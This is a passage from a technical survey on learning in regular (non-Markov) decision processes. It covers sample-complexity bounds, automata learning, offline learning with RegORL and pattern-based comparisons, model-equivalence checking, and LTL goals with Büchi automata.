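| Number of actions, \|A\| | 2 |
| Planning horizon, 1/(1 − γ) | 10 |
| Largest reward, R | 1 |
| Number of automaton states, n | 20 |
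| Inverse reachability, 1/ρ | at most 2 |
| Inverse distinguishability, 1/μ | 5 |
| Inverse degree of determinism, 1/η | about 3.3 |

A random agent hits each enemy with probability 1/2, regardless of where the enemy is more likely to stand. Both sets of enemy probabilities are therefore equally likely in every column, and ρ is at least 1/2. The hardest states to distinguish have the same column but different sets of enemy probabilities. The best evidence for telling them apart is a hit in the top row, which has probability 0.5 · 0.7 = 0.35 under one set and 0.5 · 0.3 = 0.15 under the other, so μ = 0.2. (Ronca and De Giacomo use a simpler lower bound, which gives 0.15 here.) The rarest outcomes have probability 0.3, so η = 0.3. A longer grid increases n but leaves ρ, μ and η unchanged, so this algorithm needs polynomially many steps, while S3M needs exponentially many.

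### Why none of them can be dropped

Ronca and De Giacomo prove that, if noisy parity functions are hard to learn, no algorithm has such a guarantee when any of the seven parameters is left out. For six of the parameters, they give environments in which a learner needs more and more steps while the other parameters stay the same or grow slowly.

For example, reachability can be low even when the automaton is small. Suppose an episode has up to 30 steps, ends early with probability 1/2 at each step, and offers a choice between a good and a bad action only at the last. The automaton has about 30 states, but the agent reaches the choice about once in a billion episodes. To illustrate the degree of determinism, suppose instead that the choice comes after an event with a probability of 0.001 per step. The agent then has a 37% chance of not having seen the event after 1,000 steps.

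Both examples depend on a strict definition of success. In the 2021 paper, a policy must be near-optimal after every possible history, however unlikely. If a policy were judged only by its expected return from the start, it would lose almost nothing by choosing badly in a situation that arises once in a billion episodes.

The argument for distinguishability uses noisy parity. The agent sees m random bits and then bets on whether a secret subset of them contains an odd number of 1s. It then sees the answer, which is wrong with probability, say, 10%. An automaton for this needs only about 2m states, because it tracks the position and the parity so far. But if m = 100 and two histories differ in the parity after the first bit, only a continuation that includes all the remaining bits and the answer can show the difference. Each such continuation has a probability below 2⁻⁹⁹, so μ is also below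 2⁻⁹⁹.

The hard part is the computation, which the guarantee covers along with the number of actions. About 500 episodes contain enough information to identify the subset, but there are 2¹⁰⁰ subsets to check. A standard assumption in cryptography is that no polynomial-time method can find the right one.

The printed proof has a gap here. The agent earns its reward for matching the true answer, so the reward reveals that answer without noise. Each episode then gives a linear equation for the secret subset, and about 100 independent equations are easy to solve. The argument works if the reward is for matching the noisy answer instead.

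### Polynomial but not practical

Let |Σ| be the number of possible triples of action, observation and reward. Up to constant and logarithmic factors, the general algorithm needs at most

n⁵ + (|Σ|⁵ · |A|⁵) / (ρ⁵ · η⁵) · ( 1/μ¹⁰ + (n¹⁰ · |Σ|¹⁰ · |A|¹⁰ · R¹⁰) / (ε¹⁰ · (1 − γ)³⁰) )

actions. If the user can supply an upper bound N on the number of automaton states, a simpler algorithm skips the guessing and keeps all its data. The expected number of actions is then at most

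(|A| · N · |Σ|) / (ρ · η) · ( 1/μ² + (N² · |Σ|² · |A|² · R²) / ((1 − γ)⁶ · ε²) )

With γ = 0.9, the factor (1 − γ)⁻³⁰ in the general bound is 10³⁰, while the factor (1 − γ)⁻⁶ in the other bound is 10⁶. The exponent 30 comes from the search for the number of states. The proof applies only once the guess ℓ reaches a size proportional to (1 − γ)⁻⁶, and trying all guesses up to ℓ takes about ℓ⁵ actions.

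In the grid with ten columns, |Σ| is 40. For an error of 0.1, the general bound is about 5 · 10⁸⁵ actions, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. With N = 20, the other bound is about 3 · 10¹⁸ actions, which would take over 80,000 years at a million actions per second. Doubling the length of the grid multiplies the general bound by about 34 million and the other by 64. Setting N ten times too high to be safe multiplies the other bound by 1,000.

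A polynomial bound therefore rules out exponential growth but doesn't make the algorithm practical. These numbers are upper limits from a worst-case proof, and an agent may learn much faster, but Ronca and De Giacomo report no experiments.

### Exploring with a half-learned automaton

Random exploration wastes time once the agent knows part of the automaton. *Markov Abstractions for PAC Reinforcement Learning in Non-Markov Decision Processes* (Ronca, Licks and De Giacomo, 2022) uses the known part to reach the unknown part. A Markov abstraction maps each history to one of finitely many states, such that histories with the same state give the same probabilities for the next observation and reward.

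The printed definition omits the necessary condition that histories with the same state must still share a state after any identical further step. Without it, "signal left" and "signal right" in the T-maze could share a state halfway along the corridor, because the next step looks the same. The abstraction would then have to separate the two histories again at the junction, which an agent that remembers only the state cannot do. The automata that the algorithm learns satisfy this condition by construction.

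The algorithm divides the states of its unfinished automaton into safe states, which it has identified, and candidates, which it has yet to test. R-Max chooses the actions in safe states. It either finds a near-optimal policy there or leads the agent to a candidate. Once the agent reaches a candidate, it acts at random until the episode ends, and the automata learner uses that part of the episode to decide whether the candidate is a new state or a copy of a safe one. Once a state is safe, the learner stops updating that state's statistics, because R-Max's choices would distort them. The combined algorithm has a PAC guarantee if both R-Max and the automata learner have one.

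This makes distant states easier to reach. In one variant of the slot machine, every loss sends the agent back to the start, so random exploration seldom gets far. The guided agent did better. It also learned enemy corridors of up to 64 columns. On an 8 × 8 grid that hid the agent's position in 20% of steps, it reached optimal behaviour after about 500,000 episodes.

On the tasks from 2020, however, it needed many episodes and sometimes failed to converge. It did better than the published results of S3M on the rotating slot machine but worse on the malfunction task and the maze, even though S3M has no guarantee. Ronca and colleagues blame low distinguishability. With k = 5, the malfunctioning arm fails after five pulls, so to tell whether it has had no pulls or one since the last failure, the learner has to see what happens after four more. The best evidence is five wins in a row on that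 arm, which have a probability of 0.4⁵, or about 0.01, if it has had no pulls and 0 if it has had one. In the rotating task with two arms, the corresponding difference in probability is 0.35. The simpler of the two bounds contains 1/μ², which is about 8 for the rotating task and about 10,000 for the malfunction task.

They also compared their method with a 2019 algorithm by Toro Icarte and colleagues that learns reward machines under partial observability. Neither method converged on the other's tasks. Guided exploration helps when reachability is low, but the learner still has to recognise a new state when it reaches one.

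### Active automata learning

The methods described so far explore and then look for patterns in the data. In active automata learning, the learner instead chooses which histories to examine. Most of this work builds on L∗, an algorithm by Dana Angluin in which the learner asks a teacher two kinds of questions. In a membership query, the learner asks how the unknown machine responds to a particular input sequence. In an equivalence query, the learner asks whether its current version of the machine is correct, and if it isn't, the teacher gives a counterexample.

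The learner records the answers in a table with histories as rows and possible continuations as columns. If the teacher could give exact probabilities for the slot machine, the table would begin like this:

| History | Win on arm 1 next | Win on arm 2 next |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| One loss | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| One win | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| Win, then loss | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| Two wins | 0.9 | 0.2 |

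Each distinct row becomes a state, so there are two states. The table is closed, meaning that extending a history by one step leads to a row already in the table. If two histories have the same row but behave differently later, a counterexample reveals this, and the learner adds a longer continuation as a column.

Learning a machine with deterministic outputs, such as a reward machine, takes a modest number of questions. *Online Learning of Non-Markovian Reward Models* (2020) gives a bound of order |I|² + |I| · m · n², where |I| is the number of possible inputs, n is the number of states and m is the maximum length of a counterexample.

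In *L∗-Based Learning of Markov Decision Processes* (2019), Tappler, Aichernig and colleagues extend L∗ to random outputs. One version of their algorithm assumes exact answers like those in the table. The other estimates the answers by testing the system, and they believe it is the first L∗-based method for MDPs to do so. They learn "deterministic" MDPs, in which the current state, the action and the next visible label together determine the next state. Murjani and Patel place the same condition on the automaton of an RDP, so deterministic MDPs and RDPs describe the same processes, leaving rewards aside, although Abadi and Brafman call them different extensions of the MDP.

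An agent in an RDP has no teacher to answer its queries or confirm that its automaton is correct. It can choose its actions but not its observations, so querying a history that contains a rare observation may take many attempts. It can check its automaton only by continuing to test it, so L∗ too can miss a difference between the automaton and the RDP that shows up once in a billion episodes.

### Using markers to identify the phase

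Corazza and colleagues study a special case in which the agent doesn't need to estimate distributions. Their environments switch permanently from one phase to another when a hidden pattern of events is complete, as in the simulated gene therapy. The designer supplies a marker for each phase, an event that can occur only in that phase. In the therapy example, symptoms can get worse only before the switch, and spontaneous recovery can occur only after it. A single marker proves which phase the agent was in, whereas S3M would need many similar histories to estimate the phase well.

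The TCIRL algorithm starts with a DFA that always predicts the first phase, and runs Q-learning on the observed state together with the DFA's state. After every episode, it checks the DFA's predictions against the markers. If any prediction was wrong, it stores the episode and uses a SAT solver, a program that finds solutions to logical constraints, to construct the smallest DFA that fits all stored episodes.

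They prove that the DFA eventually predicts the right phase after every history that can occur, and that the policy converges to an optimal one. Each counterexample permanently rules out a DFA, and only finitely many DFAs are no larger than the correct one. Continued random exploration eventually exposes any that are wrong. The proof requires that the markers are reliable, that some possible episode refutes each wrong DFA, and that episodes are long enough. For the gene therapy, the general limit on the necessary length is about 62,500 steps (2,500 observed states times the square of five automaton states), but 100 steps were enough in the experiments. Unlike a PAC guarantee, the theorem does not bound how long learning takes.

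In a second task, the agent controls traffic lights. Three hold-and-advance pairs in a row permanently increase congestion, so the agent should avoid this pattern. Corazza and colleagues trained each method 50 times for 500,000 steps. DQN is a form of Q-learning that uses a neural network.

| Method | Final return, gene therapy | Final return, traffic |
|---|---|---|
| TCIRL | 83.6 | 64.2 |
| DQN with the last four frames | 38.1 | 46.1 |
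| Q-learning without memory | 32.0 | 21.2 |
| DQN with the current frame only | 10.6 | 29.3 |

TCIRL finished within 0.1 points of Q-learning that was given the correct DFA from the start. It revised its DFA an average of 2.2 times in the gene therapy task and 4.6 times in the traffic task. It recovered the exact five-state DFA in all 50 gene therapy runs.

Counterfactual updates, like those CRM uses for reward machines, are valid here only between automaton states in the same phase. An optional version of TCIRL uses them with this restriction.

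### Recurrent networks

In practice, people usually give an agent memory with a recurrent neural network. The network's memory is a list of numbers, which it updates at each step using the latest input. An automaton updates its state in a similar way but has only finitely many states. Training a recurrent network requires no markers and no limit on the number of automaton states, and the inputs can be images. But the network's memory is hard to interpret, and there is no general guarantee that the network will learn to store the events that matter.

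The experiments with S3M, Markov abstractions and TCIRL do not include a recurrent network, so they don't show whether these methods learn faster than one. The DQN with four frames is a poor substitute because the relevant events may have left its window. The traffic pattern has six actions, and the gene sites can be many steps apart. A recurrent network has no fixed window, but if noisy parity is hard, no polynomial-time method of training one can learn every small RDP.

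## What can be learned from recorded data alone?

The learners in the previous section could collect more data when they needed it. In offline reinforcement learning, the learner must produce a policy from a fixed set of recorded episodes, without acting in the environment. This is harder in an RDP than in an MDP, because the records contain actions, observations and rewards but not the automaton states.

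### What the records cover

*Provably Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning in Regular Decision Processes* (Cipollone, Jonsson and colleagues, 2023) gave the first offline learning algorithm for RDPs with a PAC guarantee. The algorithm learns from records generated by a policy called the behaviour policy. Every episode has H steps, and later rewards count as much as earlier ones.

They assume that the behaviour policy is itself regular, meaning that it chooses actions based only on the automaton state. The learner knows neither the policy nor the state. The assumption matters because the learner tells automaton states apart by what follows them in the records, including the actions. If an operator acts differently on Mondays, two histories that lead to the same automaton state can have different recorded futures, and the learner may mistake them for two different states.

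The T-maze, where the signal at the start determines the correct turn at the junction, shows what else the records need. Suppose an episode lasts 11 steps, just enough to walk ten steps east and then turn north or south.

Records are useful for finding a good policy only if the behaviour policy sometimes did what the good policy does. The concentrability coefficient measures this:

C* = the maximum of d*ₜ(q, a, o) / dᵇₜ(q, a, o) over all t, q, a and o

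Here d*ₜ(q, a, o) is the probability that an agent following the optimal policy is in automaton state q at step t, takes action a and observes o. The denominator is the same probability for the behaviour policy.

If the behaviour policy always walks east and then picks north or south at random, it makes the correct turn half as often as the optimal policy, so C* = 2. If it picks one of four directions at random at every step, it makes all 11 correct moves with probability 4⁻¹¹, so C* is about 4.2 million. If it never makes the correct turn, C* is infinite.

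The last case can be hard to notice. Suppose the behaviour policy always turns away from the goal, which is on each side half the time. The records then contain as many turns north as south at a junction that always looks the same, so an analyst who counts observations and actions finds both turns well covered. C* is still infinite because it refers to automaton states, and the records contain no turn north after the signal for north.

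### Rebuilding the automaton

Cipollone and colleagues call their algorithm RegORL. It works in four steps:

1. Split the records into two halves.
2. Build an automaton from the first half.
3. In the second half, replace every observation with the automaton state that the history has reached. The result looks like data from an ordinary MDP.
4. Run any offline algorithm for MDPs on the new data. The agent follows the resulting policy by tracking the automaton's state.

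The split keeps the data for the last step independent of the accidents that shaped the automaton.

The second step uses AdaCT-H, which adapts the previous section's AdaCT algorithm to episodes of fixed length. It builds the automaton in layers, one for each step of the episode. To make a new layer, it extends every state in the previous layer by each action and observation that followed it in the records. Each extension is a candidate state, and AdaCT-H collects its continuations, the remainders of all episodes that passed through it.

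The most common candidate becomes the first state of the new layer. As in AdaCT, every other candidate becomes a new state if its continuations differ clearly from those of all states already in the layer. Otherwise AdaCT-H merges it with a similar state.

*Offline RL in Regular Decision Processes* (Deb, Cipollone and colleagues, 2025) uses a noisy version of the maze, in which each corridor cell shows one of two meaningless codes, 101 or 111, with equal probability. Suppose the data are 1,000 episodes from the policy that walks east and turns at random. The first layer then has two candidates, one for each signal, with about 500 continuations each. Half of the episodes with the signal for north end with a turn north and a reward of 1, but none with the signal for south do, so AdaCT-H keeps two states.

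Extending these two states by "east, 101" and "east, 111" gives four candidates. Two candidates with the same signal have the same future, so AdaCT-H merges them, and the new layer again has two states. By the last corridor cell there are 1,024 possible histories but still two states.

### Why single sequences are too rare

The comparison needs a threshold, because two samples from the same distribution also differ a little. AdaCT-H finds the single sequence of future steps whose frequency differs most between the two sets of continuations. It treats the states as different if that difference is at least

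√( 2 · ln(8 · (|A| · |O| · |R|)ᵏ / δ) / n )

where k is the number of steps left, n is the size of the smaller set, δ is the failure probability allowed for the test, and |A|, |O| and |R| are the numbers of actions, observations and rewards.

In the noisy T-maze, the two signals are hard to tell apart by comparing the probabilities of single sequences. A complete continuation contains nine random corridor codes and one random turn, so each has a probability of at most 2⁻¹⁰. At the start of the corridor, the largest difference for any single sequence is therefore 1/1,024, even though half of all episodes after the signal for north end with a rewarded north turn, which never happens after the other signal. A longer corridor makes the difference smaller.

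Random actions cause the same problem without any noise in the observations. In their 2024 preprint, Deb and colleagues consider an agent that moves at random in a corridor where every cell looks the same. Halfway along, only two kinds of continuation can show which signal it saw: it may return to the start and see the signal again, or it may reach the goal. A fixed sequence of k moves, each chosen at random from four, has probability 4⁻ᵏ. That is about 1 in 1,000 for five moves and less than 1 in a million for ten. (The preprint uses powers of 0.5, which would be right for two actions.)

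### Comparing sets of sequences

An analyst would not look for one exact sequence but would ask how often a reward follows a turn north. Deb and colleagues turn this idea into a language metric. A language here is a set of sequences, such as all those that contain a rewarded turn north at some point. For a chosen collection 𝒳 of languages, the distance between two distributions p and p′ is

L(p, p′) = the maximum of | p(X) − p′(X) | over all languages X in 𝒳

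If each language in 𝒳 is the set of sequences with a particular beginning, the metric is the same as the old comparison. If 𝒳 contains every possible set of sequences, the metric detects any difference, but there are too many probabilities to estimate from a reasonable amount of data.

The practical choices lie between these extremes. Deb and colleagues build their languages from patterns, and two settings control how detailed the patterns are. The first is whether a pattern specifies one, two or all three of the action, observation and reward at a step. The second is how many of these steps must occur in order, with anything allowed in between. For example, "a request, and later a delivery" has two steps.

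For the noisy T-maze, patterns about a single step are enough. With four actions, five observations and two rewards, there are 49 patterns that specify at most two parts of a step. One of them is "north with reward 1", which has probability 1/2 after one signal and 0 after the other, however long the corridor is. The threshold also becomes smaller, because the test compares 49 languages instead of 40¹¹ sequences. With δ = 0.05, the two tests compare as follows at the start of the corridor:

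| Comparison | True difference | Continuations per state before it reaches the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Single sequences | 1/1,024 | about 96 million |
| Patterns | 1/2 | 61 |

Each additional corridor cell more than quadruples the first number and leaves the second unchanged.

For the agent that moves at random, a useful pattern is "the signal for north appears again at some point". The pattern has probability 0 after the other signal. Its probability after the signal for north is the probability of returning to the start, which approaches 1 as episodes get longer. The pattern covers all routes back, so it no longer matters that each route is rare.

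The user has to choose the patterns before learning, and a poor choice can hide a difference between states. In the noisy parity task from the previous section, the answer depends on whether a secret subset of random bits contains an odd number of 1s. While some of those bits are still to come, "the answer is 1" is equally likely whether the count so far is odd or even. An algorithm that compares only the probabilities of patterns like this one would merge the odd and even states and lose the information it needs to bet well.

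### How much data the guarantee requires

Distinguishability, μ, is the smallest distance between the futures of any two automaton states in the same layer. Cipollone and colleagues originally proved that AdaCT-H needs a number of episodes proportional to 1/μ. That is surprising, because the test's threshold shrinks only with the square root of the number of continuations, so detecting a difference of μ should require about 1/μ² of them.

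Deb and colleagues found a mistake in the original proof. The corrected bound has an additional factor of √H/μ. Leaving out constants and some logarithms, the proofs now require

- H / (d · μ²) episodes when comparing single sequences, and
- ln|𝒳| / (d · μ²) episodes when comparing patterns.

Here d is the smallest nonzero probability with which the behaviour policy produces any combination of automaton state, action and observation. If a combination occurs in 1% of episodes, the learner needs 100 episodes for each continuation. The 2024 preprint still gives a bound with 1/μ, although its lemma requires on the order of 1/μ² continuations per state.

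With the constants from the proof, the theorem requires roughly 26,000 episodes for the noisy T-maze with patterns and 70 billion with single sequences. These numbers are much higher than those in the table because the theorem must account for random variation in every comparison at once.

This is only the data for building the automaton, and the MDP algorithm in the last step needs its own data. For one state-of-the-art algorithm, Cipollone and colleagues give a requirement proportional to H³ · Q · C*/ε², where Q is the number of automaton states and ε is the allowed loss in return. RegORL splits the records in half, so it needs twice the larger of the two amounts.

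Rebuilding the whole automaton can waste data on situations that hardly affect the return. A variant called AdaCT-H-A sends all rare candidates to a side state instead of trying to identify them. This lowers the return by at most ε/2, and the behaviour policy no longer has to try every action in every state. But the user has to supply upper bounds on C* and the number of automaton states.

Cipollone and colleagues also prove a lower bound that applies to every offline algorithm. For any suitable values of the parameters, there is an RDP in which a learner with fewer than about

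H/μ + C* · H²/ε²

episodes fails to find an ε-optimal policy with probability at least 1/4. In this RDP, the first observation sends the agent either to a noisy parity task or to a choice between two slot machine arms with nearly equal odds. The parity task causes the first term because the learner has to identify a secret code whose length grows with H. The arms cause the second, because finding the better of two similar arms takes many trials, and more if the behaviour policy rarely visits them.

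The lower bound measures μ by adding up the differences over all sequences, so it uses all the information in the episodes. In the noisy T-maze, this version of μ doesn't shrink as the corridor grows. The exponential data requirement there comes from how the original algorithm compares futures, so patterns can avoid it. There is still a gap between the lower bound's 1/μ and the algorithms' 1/μ².

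### Results on five tasks

Deb and colleagues tested two versions of AdaCT-H. One compares patterns about a single step, and the other compares single sequences but stores their counts in a count-min sketch, a small table with several rows. Each sequence adds to one cell in every row, and the smallest value among its cells serves as its count. Sequences that share a cell can make a count too high but never too low. The sketch saves memory, but the algorithm still goes through all the sequences, so its running time is still exponential.

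They compared both with FlexFringe, a leading tool for learning probabilistic automata, whose heuristics don't preserve the PAC guarantee. Each entry gives the average reward over 100 episodes, with the number of automaton states in brackets. The highest possible reward is 4 in the T-maze and 1 elsewhere.

| Task | Steps | FlexFringe | Sketch | Patterns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor with enemies | 5 | 1.0 (11) | 1.0 (11) | 1.0 (11) |
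| T-maze | 5 | 0.0 (29) | 4.0 (104) | 4.0 (18) |
| Cookie | 9 | 1.0 (220) | 1.0 (116) | 1.0 (91) |
| Cheese | 6 | 0.69 (669) | 0.40 (1,158) | 0.87 (1,178) |
| Mini-hall | 15 | 0.33 (897) | over 30 minutes | 0.86 (6,098) |

The corridor with enemies is the two-row grid from the previous section. In the cookie task, pressing a button makes a cookie appear in one of two rooms, and the agent sees only the room it is in. The cheese and mini-hall tasks are small mazes where several positions look the same.

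Patterns gave the best reward, or tied for it, on every task, and building the automaton never took more than 30 seconds. Deb and colleagues attribute FlexFringe's failure in the T-maze to its heuristics, which aren't designed to preserve reward. The preprint reports slightly different results with a smaller set of patterns, 0.91 on the mini-hall and 0.81 on the cheese maze, the latter with only 326 states. More detailed patterns therefore helped on one task and not on the other.

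An automaton with 6,098 states is large for the mini-hall, which has only 12 hidden positions. The agent restarts at an unknown position after reaching the goal, and the automaton has to track what the observations reveal about that position. AdaCT-H also creates new states for every step, even if the situation is the same as before. FlexFringe can build automata with loops, and it did better than AdaCT-H on longer episodes of the cheese maze.

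Deb and colleagues also varied the length of the noisy T-maze, using 100 episodes of data for each length. With patterns, the number of states grew linearly, at about two per step, and they extended the corridor to 100 cells. With the sketch, running time and the number of states grew exponentially, and 20 runs took more than half an hour once episodes exceeded 15 steps.

### When more data doesn't help

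Better comparisons can find a difference only if the behaviour policy produced the events that reveal it. *Learning Algorithms in the Limit* (2025) describes this problem for automata learning more generally. A learner with unrestricted inputs eventually sees every state followed by sequences that distinguish it from the others, but when inputs are restricted, most states remain indistinguishable and simple merging becomes unreliable. The paper proposes a more cautious rule that always merges the pair of states with the strongest evidence for a merger, but this rule can't supply missing evidence.

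Murjani and Patel (October 2026) study when records can tell two given RDPs apart. They call two models equivalent under a behaviour policy if both assign the same probability to every history that the policy can produce. By Bayes' rule,

new odds = old odds · L(h)/L′(h)

where L(h) and L′(h) are the probabilities that the two models give to the observations in the history h, given its actions. If the models are equivalent under the policy, the ratio is always 1. Someone who starts out 60% confident in the first model remains 60% confident after a million episodes.

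Their main example is a reduced T-maze with two actions, "wait" and "run". Waiting shows "left" or "right" at random. In the first model, the automaton stores the first observation, and running shows it again. The second model has no memory, and running also shows "left" or "right" at random. The behaviour policy always waits.

Under this policy, both models give every sequence of n observations the probability 2⁻ⁿ, so the odds between them never change. In the first model, the agent visits both memory states, "left" and "right", each with probability 1/2. Visiting every automaton state is therefore not enough to identify the model. Murjani and Patel checked the proofs in Lean, a proof-checking language.

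A few different episodes would settle the question. If the agent waits once and then runs, a mismatch between the two observations rules out the model with memory. A match is twice as likely with memory as without it, so ten matches in ten episodes multiply the odds in favour of the model with memory by 1,024.

In this example, a missing action is easy to spot, and an MDP learner would also have trouble with an action it has never seen. Another of their examples is harder to detect. A freight planner avoids a route for one period after every late delivery on it. In one model, delays persist into the next period, and in the other, which has no memory, they don't. The records contain many shipments on the route and many late deliveries, which is all the relevant data under the model without memory. But they contain no shipment sent just after a late delivery, the only kind for which the models'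 predictions differ.

### Searching for the missing experiment

Murjani and Patel's algorithm, PEC, decides whether two models are equivalent under a policy. It runs both automata on the same history, so its states are pairs with one state from each model. Starting from the two start states, it does the following for each pair:

1. For every action that the policy can take, compare the probabilities that the two models give to the next observation.
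2. If they differ, stop and report the pair and the action.
3. Otherwise, add all pairs that the policy can reach in one more step.

If no pairs are left, the models are equivalent. In the reduced T-maze, there are three pairs:

| State of the model with memory | State of the other model | "Wait" | "Run" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Only state | same | same |
| Left | Only state | same | different |
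| Right | Only state | same | different |

For the policy that always waits, PEC checks only the "wait" column and finds no difference. If the policy may also run, PEC stops at the second row and reports "run after seeing left", the experiment that the records lack.

The search looks at pairs of states because comparing whole histories is less convenient. The probability of a history is a product, and two different products can be equal by coincidence (1/2 · 2/3 = 1/3 · 1). In general, no finite automaton can recognise the histories on which the models differ. Using pairs of states avoids this problem because the first difference between the models must arise at a particular pair and action.

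The running time is at most proportional to |Q| · |Q′| · |A| · |O|, where Q and Q′ are the state sets of the two automata. It doesn't depend on episode length, whereas the number of histories grows exponentially with that length. In tests, PEC agreed with a check of all histories on 3,700 pairs of models. It took 4.65 seconds to certify equivalence when there were about a million pairs of states. When the models differed, it found a difference 999 steps deep in about 7 milliseconds.

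The basic search assumes that the policy can take the same actions after every history. The freight planner's rule breaks this assumption because it excludes the route after a late delivery. The search must include such a rule as a third automaton, which multiplies the computation required by that automaton's number of states. If no finite automaton can describe which actions the policy allows, PEC doesn't apply.

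### Does RegORL's assumption hold?

RegORL's guarantee requires positive distinguishability. Murjani and Patel computed μ exactly in four small environments, three of them based on tasks by Abadi and Brafman. They then changed each behaviour policy so that it sometimes took the action it had avoided:

| Environment | Behaviour policy | μ | μ after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reduced T-maze | Always waits | 0 | 1/2 |
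| Rotating slot machine | Always pulls the same arm | 0 | 1/4 |
| Cheat slot machine | Never pulls one of three arms | 0 | 1/24 |
| Rotating maze | Never moves | no states to compare | 9/256 |

The assumption fails in the first three. In the rotating maze, it holds only because the agent never reaches two different states at the same step. PEC still finds the two candidate models equivalent there, so positive distinguishability doesn't guarantee that two models can be told apart from the records.

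This result shows that the assumption can fail in simple environments, but not how often it fails in practice. Murjani and Patel chose the behaviour policies, and all four leave out an action entirely, so counting the recorded actions would have revealed the problem. The slot machine must differ from the one described earlier, in which each arm's chance of winning switches between 0.9 and 0.2, because pulling a single arm of that machine would be enough to distinguish the two states.

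If μ is exactly 0, two states have identical recorded futures. Any plan that uses only recorded actions then earns the same from both, so merging them loses nothing. The learner misses a better plan only if that plan needs an action that the records lack, and in that case C* is infinite as well. If μ is positive but very small, the records do contain a difference between the states, but a learner needs an enormous number of episodes to find it.

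Murjani and Patel show how quickly μ can shrink in a series of corridors where the informative action is in the last room. Even after they changed the behaviour policy, each additional room divided μ by four. They conclude from RegORL's original bound that each room multiplies the required data by four, but under the corrected bound the factor is 16.

### Collecting the missing data

After PEC identifies the missing experiment, someone still has to perform it, so the learning is no longer purely offline. Murjani and Patel compared data from designed experiments with data from random exploration and found no advantage for the designed experiments in the four small environments. In three of them, the two policies were identical. In the rotating slot machine, the designed data gave slightly weaker evidence than the random data, but the difference was smaller than the variation between runs.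 The informative sequences there are only two to four actions long, so a random policy soon finds them.

Design made a large difference in the longer corridors. With eight rooms, a random policy performs the right sequence with probability 1/256, and a designed policy performs it every time. A standard method from active automata learning, which goes to a known state and then acts at random, performs it with probability of about 1/8. After 25 episodes, data from the designed policy favoured the true model by a factor of about 10¹⁵ on average, compared with about 2.5 for data from the random policy.

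More exploration of one kind doesn't always help. In the cheat slot machine, the agent has to pull the second arm and then the third to unlock a higher chance of winning. A policy that never pulls the third arm, or pulls only that arm, can't discover this. Designing the sequence one action at a time also fails, because neither pull is informative alone. A designer has to search over whole sequences, which takes time exponential in their length. PEC gives the necessary length but doesn't make this search faster.

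PEC requires finitely many possible observations and exact probabilities for both models. With probabilities estimated from data, estimation error would make the exact test report a difference almost every time, so Murjani and Patel allow a tolerance τ. If the estimates are off by at most η, and the smallest real difference is γ, the result is correct for any τ between 2η and γ − 2η. In the corridors, γ was 0.5 and η was at most about 0.1 after 600 episodes per model, which left a usable range for τ. However, the policy that generated those episodes tried all the relevant actions. If an action is missing from the records, its probabilities can't be estimated from them, so the two models' predictions about that action have to come from another source.

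The user also has to supply the two models, which may be rival theories about a system or the two best candidates from a learning algorithm. An answer for one pair doesn't rule out a third model that fits the records equally well. It remains an open problem whether a dataset identifies the right RDP in a large class, such as all automata with up to 20 states.

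## Can an agent learn to satisfy a temporal-logic goal over an unlimited run?

The learners in the last two sections maximise rewards that either fade through discounting or stop after a fixed number of steps. Some goals do neither. Suppose a patrol robot has to visit checkpoint A again and again and never enter stairwell B. In LTL, this is

`G F A ∧ G ¬B`

The satisfaction probability of a policy is the probability that an infinite run under that policy satisfies the formula. The agent tries to find a policy that maximizes this probability.

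### Automata for runs without an end

A DFA gives its verdict at the last step, and an infinite run has none. A Büchi automaton instead marks some of its transitions as accepting, and it accepts a run if it takes accepting transitions infinitely often. The patrol goal needs two states:

| Automaton state | On A | On B | On neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe (start) | Safe, accepting | Trap | Safe |
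| Trap | Trap | Trap | Trap |

If the robot passes A every ten steps forever, the automaton accepts the run. If it passes A a million times and then stays in a corner forever, the automaton remains in "Safe" but takes no more accepting transitions, so it rejects the run.

Omega-regular goals are those that a Büchi automaton can recognise, and they include every LTL formula. The automaton above is deterministic, but some goals, such as `F G charged` ("from some point on, the battery is always charged"), have no deterministic Büchi automaton. Suppose a deterministic automaton recognised this goal. If the battery stays charged, the automaton must eventually take an accepting transition. If the battery then runs flat for one step and stays charged afterwards, the run still satisfies the formula, so another accepting transition must follow. Repeating this forever gives a run in which the battery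 runs flat infinitely often, but the automaton wrongly accepts it because it takes infinitely many accepting transitions.

A limit-deterministic Büchi automaton gets around this with a guess. For `F G charged`, it starts in a waiting state without accepting transitions. At any step it may move to a second state, where every charged step is accepting and any other step leads to a trap. The automaton is deterministic after that move. The agent chooses when to make the move, as an extra action, and can wait until it reaches a place where it can keep the battery charged.

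The states of the product with an MDP are again pairs of an environment state and an automaton state, and a step is accepting if its automaton transition is. The automaton must also be "good for MDPs", which means that the highest probability of satisfying the goal is the same in the product as in the original MDP. Perez, Somenzi and Trivedi (2023), in *A PAC Learning Algorithm for LTL and Omega-Regular Objectives in MDPs*, note that deterministic automata always have this property. Many nondeterministic ones lack it, because the agent would have to foresee the future to choose the right transitions. *Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives* (2025) uses good-for-MDP automata for tasks that continue forever.

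### End components

Suppose the patrol robot starts in a hall with two routes, a loop and a ledge. The loop takes ten steps, passes A once and leads back to the hall. On the ledge, the robot falls into the stairwell with probability 0.5. Otherwise it reaches a balcony, where it stays forever and every step counts as a visit to A.

An end component is a set of states, with some of their actions, in which the agent can stay forever and get from any state to any other. The product has three:

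- the hall and the loop, with the action "take the loop"
- the balcony
- the stairwell, with the automaton in "Trap"

The action "take the ledge" belongs to no end component, because the robot can't get back to the hall afterwards. An end component is accepting if it contains an accepting transition, as the loop and the balcony do.

Under every policy, a run eventually stays within some end component with probability 1. Once inside an end component, the agent can stay there forever and, with probability 1, take each of the component's actions infinitely often. It can therefore satisfy the goal with probability 1 if it reaches an accepting end component, and it fails if it never reaches one. So the highest probability of satisfying the goal is the highest probability of reaching an accepting end component. The robot starts in one, so it can satisfy the goal with probability 1 by always taking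 the loop.

If the MDP is known, a planner finds the accepting end components with a graph search and then maximises the probability of reaching them. Both steps take time polynomial in the size of the product. The graph search requires only the set of possible transitions, while the second step also requires their probabilities.

### Rewards from the automaton

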